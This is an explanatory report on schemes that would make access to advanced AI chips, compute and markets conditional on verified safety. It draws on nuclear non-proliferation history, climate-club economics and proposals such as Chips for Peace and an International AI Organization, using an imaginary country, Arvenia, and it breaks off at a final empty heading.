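# Making access to AI chips, models, talent and markets depend on verified safety

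## What does it mean to make access to AI depend on verified safety?

Conditional access to AI means supplying something AI developers want, such as advanced computer chips, only to those who meet a stated safety requirement, and stopping the supply if they no longer meet it. The idea relies on the fact that a few companies in a few allied countries make the most advanced chips, and those companies and their governments can turn buyers away. Several proposals for AI borrow from the nuclear trade, where countries have obtained fuel and equipment since the 1950s on condition that inspectors may check how they use them.

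### Models, chips and rented computers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, drew it by the amount of computing used in training, and gave 10²⁶ operations as the threshold at which governments had begun to apply extra scrutiny. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by what models can do and sets no fixed number. An inspector can check the amount of computing far more easily than a model's capabilities, but a fixed threshold goes out of date as developers learn to get the same capabilities from less computing.

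A model's weights are the many numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that other people can reuse, modify or adapt these open-weight models. Other developers keep their weights secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warned that current security may not stop sophisticated attackers.

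AI chips are processors specialised for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Belfield estimates that the most advanced ones make up about one in 400,000 of all chips. People in the field use "compute" to mean chips, data centres and electricity together.

Many developers rent their compute from cloud companies, which let customers use machines in their data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the three companies that dominate cloud computing outside China. Developers rent because building a data centre costs so much up front, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). Renting also gives the cloud company some control over the customer, because the company knows who pays, can see roughly how much computing the customer uses, and can cut off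 access.

### The five parts of a scheme

Suppose an imaginary country, Arvenia, has no chip industry and wants 50,000 advanced chips for new data centres. This is a large order, since Heim and colleagues described the advanced models of 2024 as running in data centres with tens of thousands of such chips. A scheme of conditional access would need five things before anyone shipped the chips.

1. A good to withhold. Here it is the 50,000 chips and, just as important, the generations that come after them. Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because they fall behind within months or a few years, so that Arvenia would have to keep coming back.
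2. An excluder, meaning a state, company or group able to withhold the good. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, reported that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and that one Dutch company, ASML, was the only maker of the lithography machines that such chips require. If another seller exists, Arvenia has an outside option, and the excluder's refusal counts for less.
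3. A safety requirement. Say that Arvenian law must make developers test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and keep any model that fails off the market.
4. A body that checks. An international agency might read the test results, repeat a sample of the tests and visit the data centres. Gathering evidence of this kind is verification.
5. A rule for losing and regaining access. If a developer releases an untested model, Arvenia might have ninety days to put the matter right before shipments stop, and shipments might resume after two clean inspections.

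The ninety days and the two inspections are invented, but a real scheme would need similar figures. It would also need a body to check compliance, since otherwise Arvenia would only have to promise it. And if Arvenia had no way to regain access, it would have little reason to comply once the shipments had stopped.

### Bans, sanctions and licences

Governments already restrict the sale of AI chips, mostly according to who the buyer is. In October 2022 the United States banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI. Under a rule like that, a Chinese developer with excellent safety practices is refused just as a reckless one is, and neither can do anything about it. Belfield defends conditional access by contrasting it with such rules, since it would at least give a country such as China a path to looser restrictions if it could offer assurances that others can verify.

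Sanctions punish conduct that may have nothing to do with AI. Suppliers might have excellent reasons to cut off Arvenia's chips for invading a neighbour, but doing so would weaken the safety bargain, because Arvenia would learn that meeting the safety requirement does not secure its supply. The founders of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, saw a version of this problem. Article III.C of its Statute forbids the agency to make its help subject to political, economic or military conditions that are incompatible with the Statute.

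Ordinary domestic licensing is the third related policy. A government that requires a licence for a rocket launch or a high-risk biology experiment relies on its own courts and fines, which it can enforce only within its borders. It does not need to control any scarce good. The distinction blurs when a government withholds chips as the penalty. Belfield suggests that states could let only those developers that accept oversight accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run. That is conditional access inside one country, with the government excluding developers that refuse.

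### Who takes the test

The party examined may be a state, a company or a single data centre. For example, an agreed body might examine Arvenia's AI laws and how well officials enforce them, then certify the whole country, which would allow all its companies to buy. Belfield attributes this design to a 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues for an International AI Organisation, modelled on the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and money-laundering rules. Belfield prefers an agency that would monitor firms and facilities, as the IAEA does, but treats the difference between the two designs as one of degree.

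Certifying states keeps the number of tests small and uses regulators who already have legal powers. But Arvenia's careful companies lose their chips when a careless one breaks the rules, and a government has to police projects it may want to succeed. O'Keefe warns that states may be lenient with their national champions and may find their own AI projects harder to regulate than private ones.

A test of companies still applies when a developer works abroad. If Arvenia's largest developer rents machines in three countries, the cloud companies there could each check that it holds a valid licence and refuse service if it does not. Testing a data centre is the most concrete option, because inspectors can visit and count the machines, but a developer that passes at one site may do its riskiest work at another.

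### Safety, security and non-diversion

People often use "safe" to mean one of three things. Safety here means that an AI system does not cause serious harm. Security means that nobody can steal the system. Non-diversion means that chips stay where the supplier sold them, with the licensed user and for the licensed use.

Arvenia could satisfy any one of these and fail the others. All 50,000 chips might sit under guard in the right buildings while a developer uses them to train a model that helps its users build a biological weapon. A model that seems harmless might run on servers that a foreign intelligence service can read. Or 5,000 chips might leave by lorry for a neighbouring country while the remaining 45,000 run models that pass every test.

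Safety, security and non-diversion each require different evidence. Judging safety requires testing the model, but O'Keefe concedes that the right content for safety standards is an open question because researchers do not know how to solve all the safety problems. Judging security requires examining a developer's defences. RAND, an American research institute, grades these from level 1 to level 5, and Belfield reported in September 2024 that no AI company met level 3, the point at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Judging non-diversion requires locating the chips. Some checks are harder than others. Heim and colleagues show that a cloud company can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute the job has used, but cannot tell whether the customer ran a particular safety test without seeing the customer's code and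 data. This makes it tempting to treat a count of chips as proof of safety.

The IAEA Statute treats safety, security and safeguards separately. Article III.A.6 covers standards for protecting health, life and property, and Article IX.H covers guarding the agency's stored material against theft and sabotage. Article III.A.5 covers "safeguards", which in nuclear usage are checks that nobody diverts peaceful material to military use. Newcomers often mistake them for measures to prevent reactor accidents.

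### The nuclear bargain

After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed. One explanation is that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies that draw nuclear lessons for AI.

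By December 1953 the Soviet Union had its own nuclear bombs. In the *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the UN General Assembly, US President Eisenhower (1953) admitted that the American monopoly had ended some years before and that other countries, possibly all of them, would eventually share the knowledge. He proposed an international agency that would work somewhat like a bank. Governments would contribute uranium and fissionable material (the kind that can sustain a nuclear reaction), and the agency would allot it to medicine, agriculture and electricity. The plan involved little inspection, and he recommended it partly because it could begin without the mutual suspicion that a complete system of worldwide inspection would arouse.

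The conditions arrived with the agency itself. States adopted the IAEA Statute (1956) in October of that year, and it took effect on 29 July 1957. Under Articles XI and XII, a country that wants the agency's help with a project must promise not to use that help for any military purpose, and must admit inspectors, who have access at all times to the places, data and people they need to see. When inspectors report a breach, the agency's board calls on the country to correct it. If the country does not do so within a reasonable time, the board can suspend supplies and call for the return of what the country has received. Article XII contains no procedure for starting supplies again. (Belfield's scheme for chips is nearly as brief on this point: if an excluded country comes into compliance, the members can reassess.)

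Those inspections covered only projects that the agency helped with or that states asked it to inspect. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, went much further. Countries without nuclear weapons promise in Article II not to make or acquire them, and in Article III.1 they accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. Article III.2 makes access conditional by barring every party from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards. In return, Article IV provides a right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

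The NPT is an awkward model for AI in two ways. Under Article III.1, the purpose of safeguards is to prevent the diversion of nuclear energy from peaceful uses to weapons, so a country could run a dangerous reactor and still comply with the treaty. Making chip sales depend on safety would apply the same kind of bargain to a condition that is harder to check. The supply clause is also narrower than some accounts suggest. Belfield describes Article III as restricting exports to states that have not been found compliant with IAEA safeguards, but the text applies the condition to the material and doesn't mention a finding about the country as a whole. An agreement that withheld chips from every country without a certificate would therefore be stricter than the NPT's supply clause.

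The bargain was also unequal. During the negotiations in 1967, Japan and the European Community's members without nuclear weapons objected that only countries like them would have to accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear work, according to the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. The United States later signed an agreement on safeguards at home, which took effect in December 1980. A chip scheme in which supplier countries inspect their customers but exempt themselves would invite the same complaint.

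Even so, the arrangement has lasted. Sastry and colleagues partly credit it for the low rate of nuclear proliferation, but note that North Korea built up its capacity partly through illegal procurement networks. The arrangement was also slow to develop. Belfield dates the model agreement for full inspections to the early 1970s, nearly two decades after Eisenhower's speech.

### Why chips are not uranium

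*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sets the goal of treating advanced AI chips the way governments treat enriched uranium. The comparison partly holds, because both are physical, expensive and hard to make, and a government can count them. Chips are easier to control in one respect, since some steps in their production depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use goods monitored by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Sastry and colleagues, who develop the comparison at length, add that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing.

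For anyone designing a scheme, the differences between AI chips and nuclear material matter more than the similarities. Highly enriched uranium has few uses, but the chips that train a dangerous model also serve hospitals, banks and search engines. Refusing access to chips therefore does far more harm to bystanders, and possessing them reveals little about intent. Chips are also not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them as they detect nuclear material. Much of what nuclear inspectors do relies on matching radiation to the known properties of uranium and plutonium, and has no equivalent for chips.

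Chips also become obsolete, while uranium stays usable, which helps whoever is denying access. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how better algorithms steadily reduce the computing that a given capability requires, so a limit on chips becomes less effective each year. Growth in the number of chips is a further problem. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that stop advancing their AI while their compute keeps doubling every six months. The country behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six months two years later. Gan presents these figures as an illustrative scenario and not as estimates, but the catch-up time shrinks because compute grows, which would not happen with a fixed stock of uranium.

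Hatz argues that such differences do not make the comparison useless, because researchers often use it to work out what will *not* carry over to AI. Model weights are the clearest example of something that doesn't. Knowing how a bomb works has seldom been enough to build one, since the builder still needs the material. But someone who has a frontier model's weights can skip the training run, which needed the enormous supply of chips, and running a copy takes much less computing power than training. If the developer of such a model published its weights, or a thief did, Arvenia could run it without receiving its 50,000 chips.

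## Why would shutting others out make anyone safer?

If refusing to ship chips to Arvenia makes anyone safer, it does so mainly by changing what Arvenia, or another country watching, decides to do about safety, because the refusal itself doesn't test any models or fix any flaws. Economists have studied this kind of pressure for decades, mostly in trade and environmental treaties, and the argument for conditional access borrows heavily from their work.

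### Public goods and free riders

A public good is a benefit that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that nobody can withhold from those who did not pay. Clean air is the usual example. Much of AI safety fits the definition. If Arvenia's developers hold back a model that would help its users make a pandemic virus, people everywhere are safer, including people whose governments did nothing. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make the same point about test suites and records of rare AI failures, which help so many people besides their makers that the market supplies too few of them. (Some of AI safety is an ordinary private good. A hospital that buys a reliable diagnostic system gets most of the benefit itself, and the developer can charge for it.)

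A free rider enjoys a public good and leaves the cost to others. In *Climate Clubs*, William Nordhaus (2015) estimated how much free riding weakens efforts to cut carbon emissions. In the simplest version of his model, a government acting alone sets a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a ton of carbon dioxide times its country's share of the world economy. Ten equal countries would then make a tenth of the effort that would be best for all of them together. Using countries' actual sizes, the figure is about 12 per cent.

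Similar arithmetic applies to AI. A country that would bear 5 per cent of the harm from an AI disaster has reason to spend on precautions only until an extra dollar saves it one dollar. At that point an extra dollar saves the world as a whole twenty dollars, but the country has no reason of its own to spend more.

### Adding a fence

James Buchanan's 1965 theory of clubs deals with goods that fall between public and private, such as a shared swimming pool. Each new member lowers everyone's share of the cost but makes the pool more crowded, so there is a best number of members. The arrangement works because a fence keeps out people who don't pay. A benefit that members share and can deny to outsiders is called a club good.

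Nordhaus lists four conditions for a successful club. There must be something to share, every member must be better off even after dues, members must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders without much harm to themselves, and no member must want to leave. A stable climate and AI safety both fail the third condition because no club can keep outsiders from benefiting from them. Nordhaus's solution was to tie climate cooperation to trade, which a club can restrict. Members of a "climate club" would charge a tariff on all imports from non-members, so countries would join to protect their trade and would have to cut their emissions to do so. Conditional access does the same with chips. Unlike the swimmers in Buchanan's club, though, members of a safety club want as many others as possible to join.

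Nordhaus calls the tariff an external penalty because it comes from a relationship unrelated to the original problem. Withholding chips is only partly external, because chips are an input to the activity that worries the club. A tariff on Arvenian shoes would only punish a dangerous project, while withholding chips can also slow it down.

### Fifteen regions and forty-four clubs

To find out how large a penalty would have to be, Nordhaus built a model that divides the world into 15 regions, each with its own output, emissions, trade and cost of cutting emissions. He tested 44 possible clubs, combining four minimum carbon prices for members ($12.50, $25, $50 and $100 per ton of carbon dioxide) with eleven tariffs on outsiders (0 to 10 per cent, in steps of one point). For each club, a computer program started with a set of members and let randomly chosen groups of regions join or leave whenever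 the whole group would gain. A club counted as stable once the program could find no group that would gain by switching.

With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. A club that started with the countries that had accepted limits under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, fell apart in every run. But at carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a tariff of 2 per cent or more brought in all or nearly all the regions. At $50, a 5 per cent tariff secured over 90 per cent of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff left some regions outside.

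Suppose, as Nordhaus does, that the other rich countries have formed a club with a $25 carbon price. Without a tariff, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4 per cent tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining.

The failure at $100 matters most for AI. A higher carbon price makes membership more expensive, but the loss from being outside stays the same, so more regions prefer to pay the tariff. When few regions belong, few charge the tariff, so staying out costs even less. At medium tariffs, the global average carbon price was lower with a $100 target than with a $50 one. A very strict AI standard could fail in the same way, producing less safety than a moderate standard that most countries accept.

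Nordhaus assumed in his model that each extra ton of carbon does about the same damage, and warned that clubs might behave differently if damage became catastrophic beyond some threshold. Many of the worst fears about AI involve such a threshold, where one badly handled system does more harm than thousands of minor failures. In that case, getting 14 regions out of 15 to comply may achieve far less than 93 per cent of the benefit of full compliance.

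### Retaliation and payments

The most damaging criticism is that outsiders may retaliate. Nordhaus assumed that they would not answer the tariff with tariffs of their own, and proposed changing trade law to forbid it. In *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, Hagen and Schneider allowed retaliation in their own model and found that sanctions helped only if the club was already large and included both Europe and the United States. Sanctions could cause substantial economic losses even when the club grew. *Boon or Bane?*, also by Hagen and Schneider, finds that below a certain size, retaliation destabilises the club and cooperation collapses altogether.

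Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, also allowed outsiders to retaliate but got a much more hopeful result. They calculated the most effective trade penalties available to a club's founders, then looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join. With the European Union as the only founder, the club achieved 33 per cent of the best possible cut in emissions. With the United States as a second founder, the carbon price could reach $53. Adding China raised it to $89 and the share of the best possible cut to 68 per cent. These results are more hopeful than Hagen and Schneider's partly because Farrokhi and Lashkaripour lowered the carbon price until every country accepted it. But the two papers still disagree about whether a single large founder can be enough, as Farrokhi and Lashkaripour find. For chips, both papers' results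 imply that customers need to depend on the founders for more than chips, because a country that loses its chip supply can withhold something in return.

Researchers also disagree about paying countries to join. Nordhaus left payments out because members could fight over them without end. If three countries split 300 units equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then make one of them a better offer. Dutta and Mateen (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion using a formal model of the club. Without payments, the club had at most three members. It grew to half of all countries when members could pay outsiders, and full membership became possible when outsiders could pay too. This suggests an AI scheme should offer something in addition to chips, such as help with the cost of testing.

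Linking safety to trade can also damage trade. *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* (Limão, 2002) studies agreements that let governments use one policy to punish a breach of the other. If a government values the two policies independently, the link strengthens cooperation on one but weakens it on the other. A chip supplier that uses its trading leverage for AI safety has less left for keeping markets open.

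### When an agreement enforces itself

There is no world government to force countries to sign a treaty or keep it. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 1999) argues that an agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing. Each country must prefer to join and comply, and if one defects, the others must want to carry out the punishment they threatened.

Trade penalties make a country better off joining once enough others have, because an outsider loses more trade as the membership grows. Without the penalties, it would do better to stay out whatever the others did. The practical task is then to gather enough founding members that other countries prefer to join.

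But the country also has to believe the threat. A bigger temptation to defect requires a harsher penalty, and harsher penalties usually hurt the countries imposing them more, which makes the threat less believable. Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would do the most good. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, largely avoided this problem because its members had their own reason to ban trade with outsiders, which was to stop production from moving abroad.

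A scheme can also fail because its standards are too weak. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, says that a treaty must attract members, make them comply and change what they do, all at once. The UN's framework convention on climate change had almost every country as a member and a perfect record of compliance, but it did not require anyone to cut emissions. Adding penalties can make this worse, since members who fear a penalty may weaken the rules until nobody can break them. Certifying a hundred countries under a chip scheme would prove little if the standard only required developers to do what they were already doing.

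Barrett (1999) also argues that an agreement that can deter countries from staying out can deter cheating without further penalties. The worst a cheat can do is behave like a non-member, and the penalty for non-membership already covers that. This works only if somebody notices the cheating.

### Two conditions for joining and staying honest

Let *v* be the value to Arvenia of having access, in each period, over and above its outside option. Let *c* be the cost of complying in each period, which includes both the tests and any delay they cause. Arvenia joins if

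*v* ≥ *c*.

Once it has joined, Arvenia could take the chips and skip the tests. One period of cheating saves it *c*. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors detect the cheating, and *T* the number of periods for which suppliers then refuse to sell. In each of those periods Arvenia loses *v* but no longer pays *c*, so it is worse off by *v* − *c*. Leaving aside any preference for money now over money later, and comparing one period of cheating with none, Arvenia stays honest if

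*pT*(*v* − *c*) ≥ *c*.

Suppose access is worth 10 and compliance costs 3. If Arvenia would lose access for one period, the chance of detection must be at least 3/7, or 0.43, to deter cheating. If it would lose access for three periods, 0.14 is enough. Now suppose a rival supplier starts selling decent chips, so access is worth only 4. Arvenia still gains from membership, but it would lose only 3 from three periods of exclusion, the same as it gains from cheating, so inspectors would have to catch it every time. The table gives the minimum chance of detection for these and some other cases.

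| Value of access (*v*), with *c* = 3 | Excluded for 1 period | Excluded for 3 periods | Excluded for 6 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 4 | impossible | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Rearranging the second condition gives *v* ≥ *c*(1 + 1/*pT*). If detection is likely and exclusion is long, 1/*pT* is close to zero and Barrett is right that deterring cheating takes nothing extra. Otherwise, access has to be worth much more than compliance costs. With three periods of exclusion, a country that values access at between 3 and 4 will join and then cheat, however good the inspectors are. The number of members would therefore be a misleading measure of compliance.

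Secrecy makes the second condition harder to meet. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms whose rivals see a new capability only after a lag. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking an agreed pace more attractive. If Arvenia could cheat for two periods before inspectors could notice, it would save 6 instead of 3. With access worth 10 and three periods of exclusion, the required chance of detection would double to 0.29. A government that cares little about the distant future is also harder to deter, because the punishment always comes after the gain.

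### What refusal costs the supplier

Longer exclusion also costs the supplier money, so it is a less cheap substitute for inspectors than it looks. Nordhaus's tariff is unusual because a small tariff benefits the country that charges it. Most sanctions, including a refusal to sell chips, hurt both sides. The supplier alone loses the sale, while the whole world shares any gain in safety.

This gives the country that shuts others out a free-rider problem of its own. Suppose, with invented figures, that selling Arvenia its 50,000 chips would earn the supplier country $1 billion in profit, and that refusing would reduce risk by an amount worth $3 billion to the world, including $600 million to the supplier. The world is better off if the supplier refuses, but the supplier would give up $1 billion to gain $600 million, so it sells. A second supplier makes the problem worse, because each knows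 that the other may take the order, and then its own refusal achieves nothing.

Some suppliers would be happy to refuse access anyway, because they see the buyer as a rival. That makes their threat to withhold access believable but weakens their promise to grant it once the buyer passes safety tests. A buyer such as Arvenia has no reason to pay for testing if it expects the supplier to find another excuse afterward.

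Eichner and Pethig (2015) studied an embargo against countries that free ride on a climate agreement, which is similar to refusing to sell chips. In their numerical examples, the embargo was sometimes unnecessary, sometimes ineffective and sometimes counterproductive. In other cases it held together a global agreement that would otherwise have failed, but only if outsiders believed a threat that the members would not have wanted to carry out. Payments among the members made the threat credible in some of those cases. With chips, the other members would compensate the chip-making countries for lost sales, which would be hard to justify to taxpayers.

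Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, suggest making enforcement a condition of membership. Their proposed organisation would certify a country only if its own laws cut off uncertified countries. A supplier that sold to an uncertified Arvenia would risk losing its own certificate, and therefore its access to the other members' AI markets. This reverses the usual problem, they observe, because countries would have to act together to *avoid* enforcing the rules.

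That is a good answer for a country that is one supplier among several. It works less well for a country that is the only source of some essential machine. That country can shut others out because nobody else makes the machine, but for the same reason its partners would have to give up the machine to punish it. Catalini and colleagues would instead restrict access to markets, with democracies admitting only AI services that meet verifiable safety standards. They expect limits on compute exports only to buy time. Closing a market also tends to please local companies, whereas an export ban takes customers away from them, although consumers are worse off either way.

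### Would an outsider take less care?

The benefit described so far comes from the threat of being shut out, and if that threat worked perfectly, suppliers would never have to refuse anyone. But some regions stayed out in Nordhaus's harder cases, and some countries would surely stay out of an AI scheme. They could become more dangerous than before if they skipped safety work to make up for missing chips, whereas a country outside the climate club goes on emitting much as it did before.

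Suppose that without exclusion, Arvenia has a 40 per cent chance of building a dangerously capable model this decade and, if it builds one, a 10 per cent chance of mishandling it. The overall risk is 4 per cent. If exclusion halves the first figure but raises the second to 25 per cent, the risk rises to 5 per cent. These numbers are also invented, but they show that exclusion reduces the risk only if it cuts the chance of building the model by a larger factor than it raises the chance of mishandling it.

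Formal models of technology races give different answers, largely because they rest on different assumptions about who can cause the disaster. Armstrong and colleagues published one of the best-known models in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. In this model, each firm has a capability, which is how fast it could develop the technology without precautions, and precautions slow it down. The fastest firm after precautions wins, and the world bears whatever risk that firm took. Every firm is tempted to cut safety to win, which pushes its rivals to do the same. However, a firm with a big lead can be careful and still come first.

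In Armstrong's model, exclusion helps because taking chips away from the runner-up widens the leader's margin. Having fewer competitors may also help. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. But the race in Armstrong's model ends when somebody wins, so a careless loser does no harm. The model therefore leaves out the danger that Arvenia could finish second and still release a pandemic virus.

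In Gan's model of two countries, the follower starts six months behind, works at full speed unless an agreement restrains it, and can cause a global catastrophe however careful the leader is. It catches up through its own research and through the spread of the leader's advances, which closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month. Withholding chips would slow the follower's research but could leave much of that spread unaffected. Gan also considers an agreement that commits the follower to using the leader's safety research. A supplier would have more difficulty getting a country to agree to this after cutting it off.

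An outsider may not be careful for its own sake, even though a catastrophe would hit it too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if everyone suffers the catastrophe regardless of who causes it, a player faces the risk whether it moves first or lets its rival do so. The risk then cancels out, and only the fear of losing affects the choice. This holds only if the risk is equally large either way, so a country that could lower it by holding back would have a reason to hold back. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms may race forever when the risk is low but not when it is high.

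There is also some experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This supports the worry about outsiders, but not conclusively. The participants were individuals playing a game in which unsafe development offered a way to catch up. A country that lacks chips may save little time by skipping tests, because the shortage of chips is what slows it down.

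How much an outsider will risk also depends on what it loses by coming second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard who each choose between racing and a moratorium. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is small, the laggard has little to gain by accepting the extra danger of racing. *W* is smaller for a laggard that complies and receives chips and AI services than for one that is refused them. So when a supplier makes access more valuable to get more countries to join and stay honest, it also gives any country that still refuses to join a stronger reason to race.

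## What schemes of this kind have been proposed for AI?

Several researchers have worked out in some detail who would certify a country like Arvenia, what suppliers would withhold if it failed, and who would decide. Most of their proposals rely on chips and leave much of the everyday regulation to national governments. The researchers disagree most about China. One expects to leave it out, while another would put it in charge alongside the United States.

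### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries based on their AI laws and enforcement, and leave national regulators to oversee companies. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so it excludes systems that a state builds under its own authority for its military or intelligence services.

A certified country might have to require three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train or release a model whose training takes more than about 10²⁴ operations. Companies that use more than a set amount of computing for training would need another. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third, which would provide much of the enforcement because licensed data centres could not rent machines to unlicensed developers. Their operators would also have to account for every chip they bought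 and report customers who train frontier models.

Members would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and they could refuse to export chips and other inputs to those countries. The import rule is useful against a country that makes its own chips, since its companies still want foreign customers. It would be hard to apply to software, though, because software doesn't pass through a port.

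Trager and colleagues expect a certificate to be necessary for buying chips but probably not sufficient, because governments also restrict chips for other reasons. This is a weakness of the export rule, since Arvenia could rewrite its laws, pass the examination and still be refused chips. They mention this problem only in a footnote.

Making enforcement a condition of certification would discourage members from quietly selling to outsiders, but founding governments would need more political will to join than they would for a voluntary version. If an important market left, other members might also stop enforcing, until the scheme became voluntary or collapsed.

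Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO's board follow the IAEA's rule of reserving seats for the countries currently most advanced in the technology. Leading AI countries, presumably including China, would hold reserved seats alongside countries with little AI industry, and the list would change as countries advanced. They anticipate that rivals may try to use monitoring to learn each other's secrets, which is one reason they would have national regulators deal with the companies instead of foreign inspectors. A small group of countries could start the scheme and admit others later.

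### Chips for Peace

Under O'Keefe's proposal, members would promise to regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep outsiders from undermining these efforts, partly by controlling exports of chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models. Each promise makes the others easier to keep. For example, sharing benefits compensates countries for the cost of regulation, and export controls make it harder for a country to gain by refusing to regulate.

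The regulation would be fairly narrow. Developers would test frontier models for specific dangerous capabilities before release, and models without those capabilities would fall outside the scheme. An intergovernmental body would publish the standards, and members would write them into their own laws. The body's experts would inspect members, and members would review one another. The most influential members would also use their intelligence services and diplomacy to find and correct lapses. A country that failed to comply would risk expulsion, which would cut off its access to frontier hardware and software.

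Relying on intelligence and diplomacy would, in practice, give the United States far more influence than a formal vote would. O'Keefe sees the danger and suggests procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of powerful members, but doesn't specify them.

The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, and most countries willing to accept the package could join. O'Keefe leaves open whether members must be democracies, but warns that the scheme would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and remained outside. The allies have the most to offer China while it still needs their chips, but that is also when they have the least reason to let it in.

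### Arvenia applies for its chips

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards and check whether countries meet them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The agreement would need active help from only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

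Building all this could take decades. The suppliers would first set up a registry of advanced chips, which could start with reports from just six companies. They would then add records showing who is responsible for each chip, followed by security features in the hardware. They would withhold chips on safety grounds only in the last stage. Suppose that stage has arrived and Arvenia applies for its 50,000 chips.

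Arvenia first passes a law requiring its developers to notify the government before a frontier training run, submit a risk assessment, protect the model's weights and share their test results. The agency compares the law with its own standards and checks whether Arvenian developers have published what they promised. It may also send auditors to the largest data centres. To protect trade secrets, the auditors might only check randomly chosen racks of chips for tampering with the monitoring equipment. Once the agency finds Arvenia compliant, the suppliers ship the chips and the registry records where each one goes.

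Two years later, Arvenia's largest developer starts a huge training run without telling anyone. Usage reports from the data centre show thousands of chips running an undeclared job. The agency asks the government to stop the run, but the government is proud of the developer and does nothing. The agency then withdraws its finding of compliance, and the supplier countries stop new shipments.

The 50,000 chips already in Arvenia still work. Belfield describes a hardware feature that would slow or stop a chip unless it kept receiving a signed certificate from abroad. The feature is meant for smuggled chips, but suppliers could use it here too. Without it, the penalty would grow only gradually, as Arvenia's chips fell behind newer ones, and the undeclared run could finish long before the penalty had much effect.

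Much of this story is invented, because Belfield sets no deadline for Arvenia to correct the breach and does not say who would vote on its status or hear an appeal. Those details matter a lot to a country deciding whether to build its data centres around imported chips.

### Haves and have-nots

Critics say the NPT unfairly divides the world into countries that may have a dangerous technology and countries that may not. Belfield accepts that the Secure Chips Agreement would invite the same criticism, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip buyers that might resent it. A partial answer is that Arvenia could move from one group to the other by changing its laws, whereas a country without nuclear weapons cannot earn the right to have them under the NPT.

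The supplier countries are in a different position. If an American developer broke the rules, the United States' partners would have to withhold chips from the United States. In principle they could, because Taiwan makes the chips and the Netherlands makes the essential machines. But Belfield doubts that allies could use these resources to compete with an American AI project that shut them out, since the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence. The same dependence would make them reluctant to punish the United States for a safety violation. So the objection stands, at least for the most powerful supplier.

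This point applies even more strongly to China. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, because of the general hostility between the United States and China, China's anger at the existing chip controls and fears of Chinese espionage. The Secure Chips Agreement is supposed to offer China a path to looser restrictions, but that path would exist only if the agency also assessed non-member countries.

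### A halt led by the United States and China

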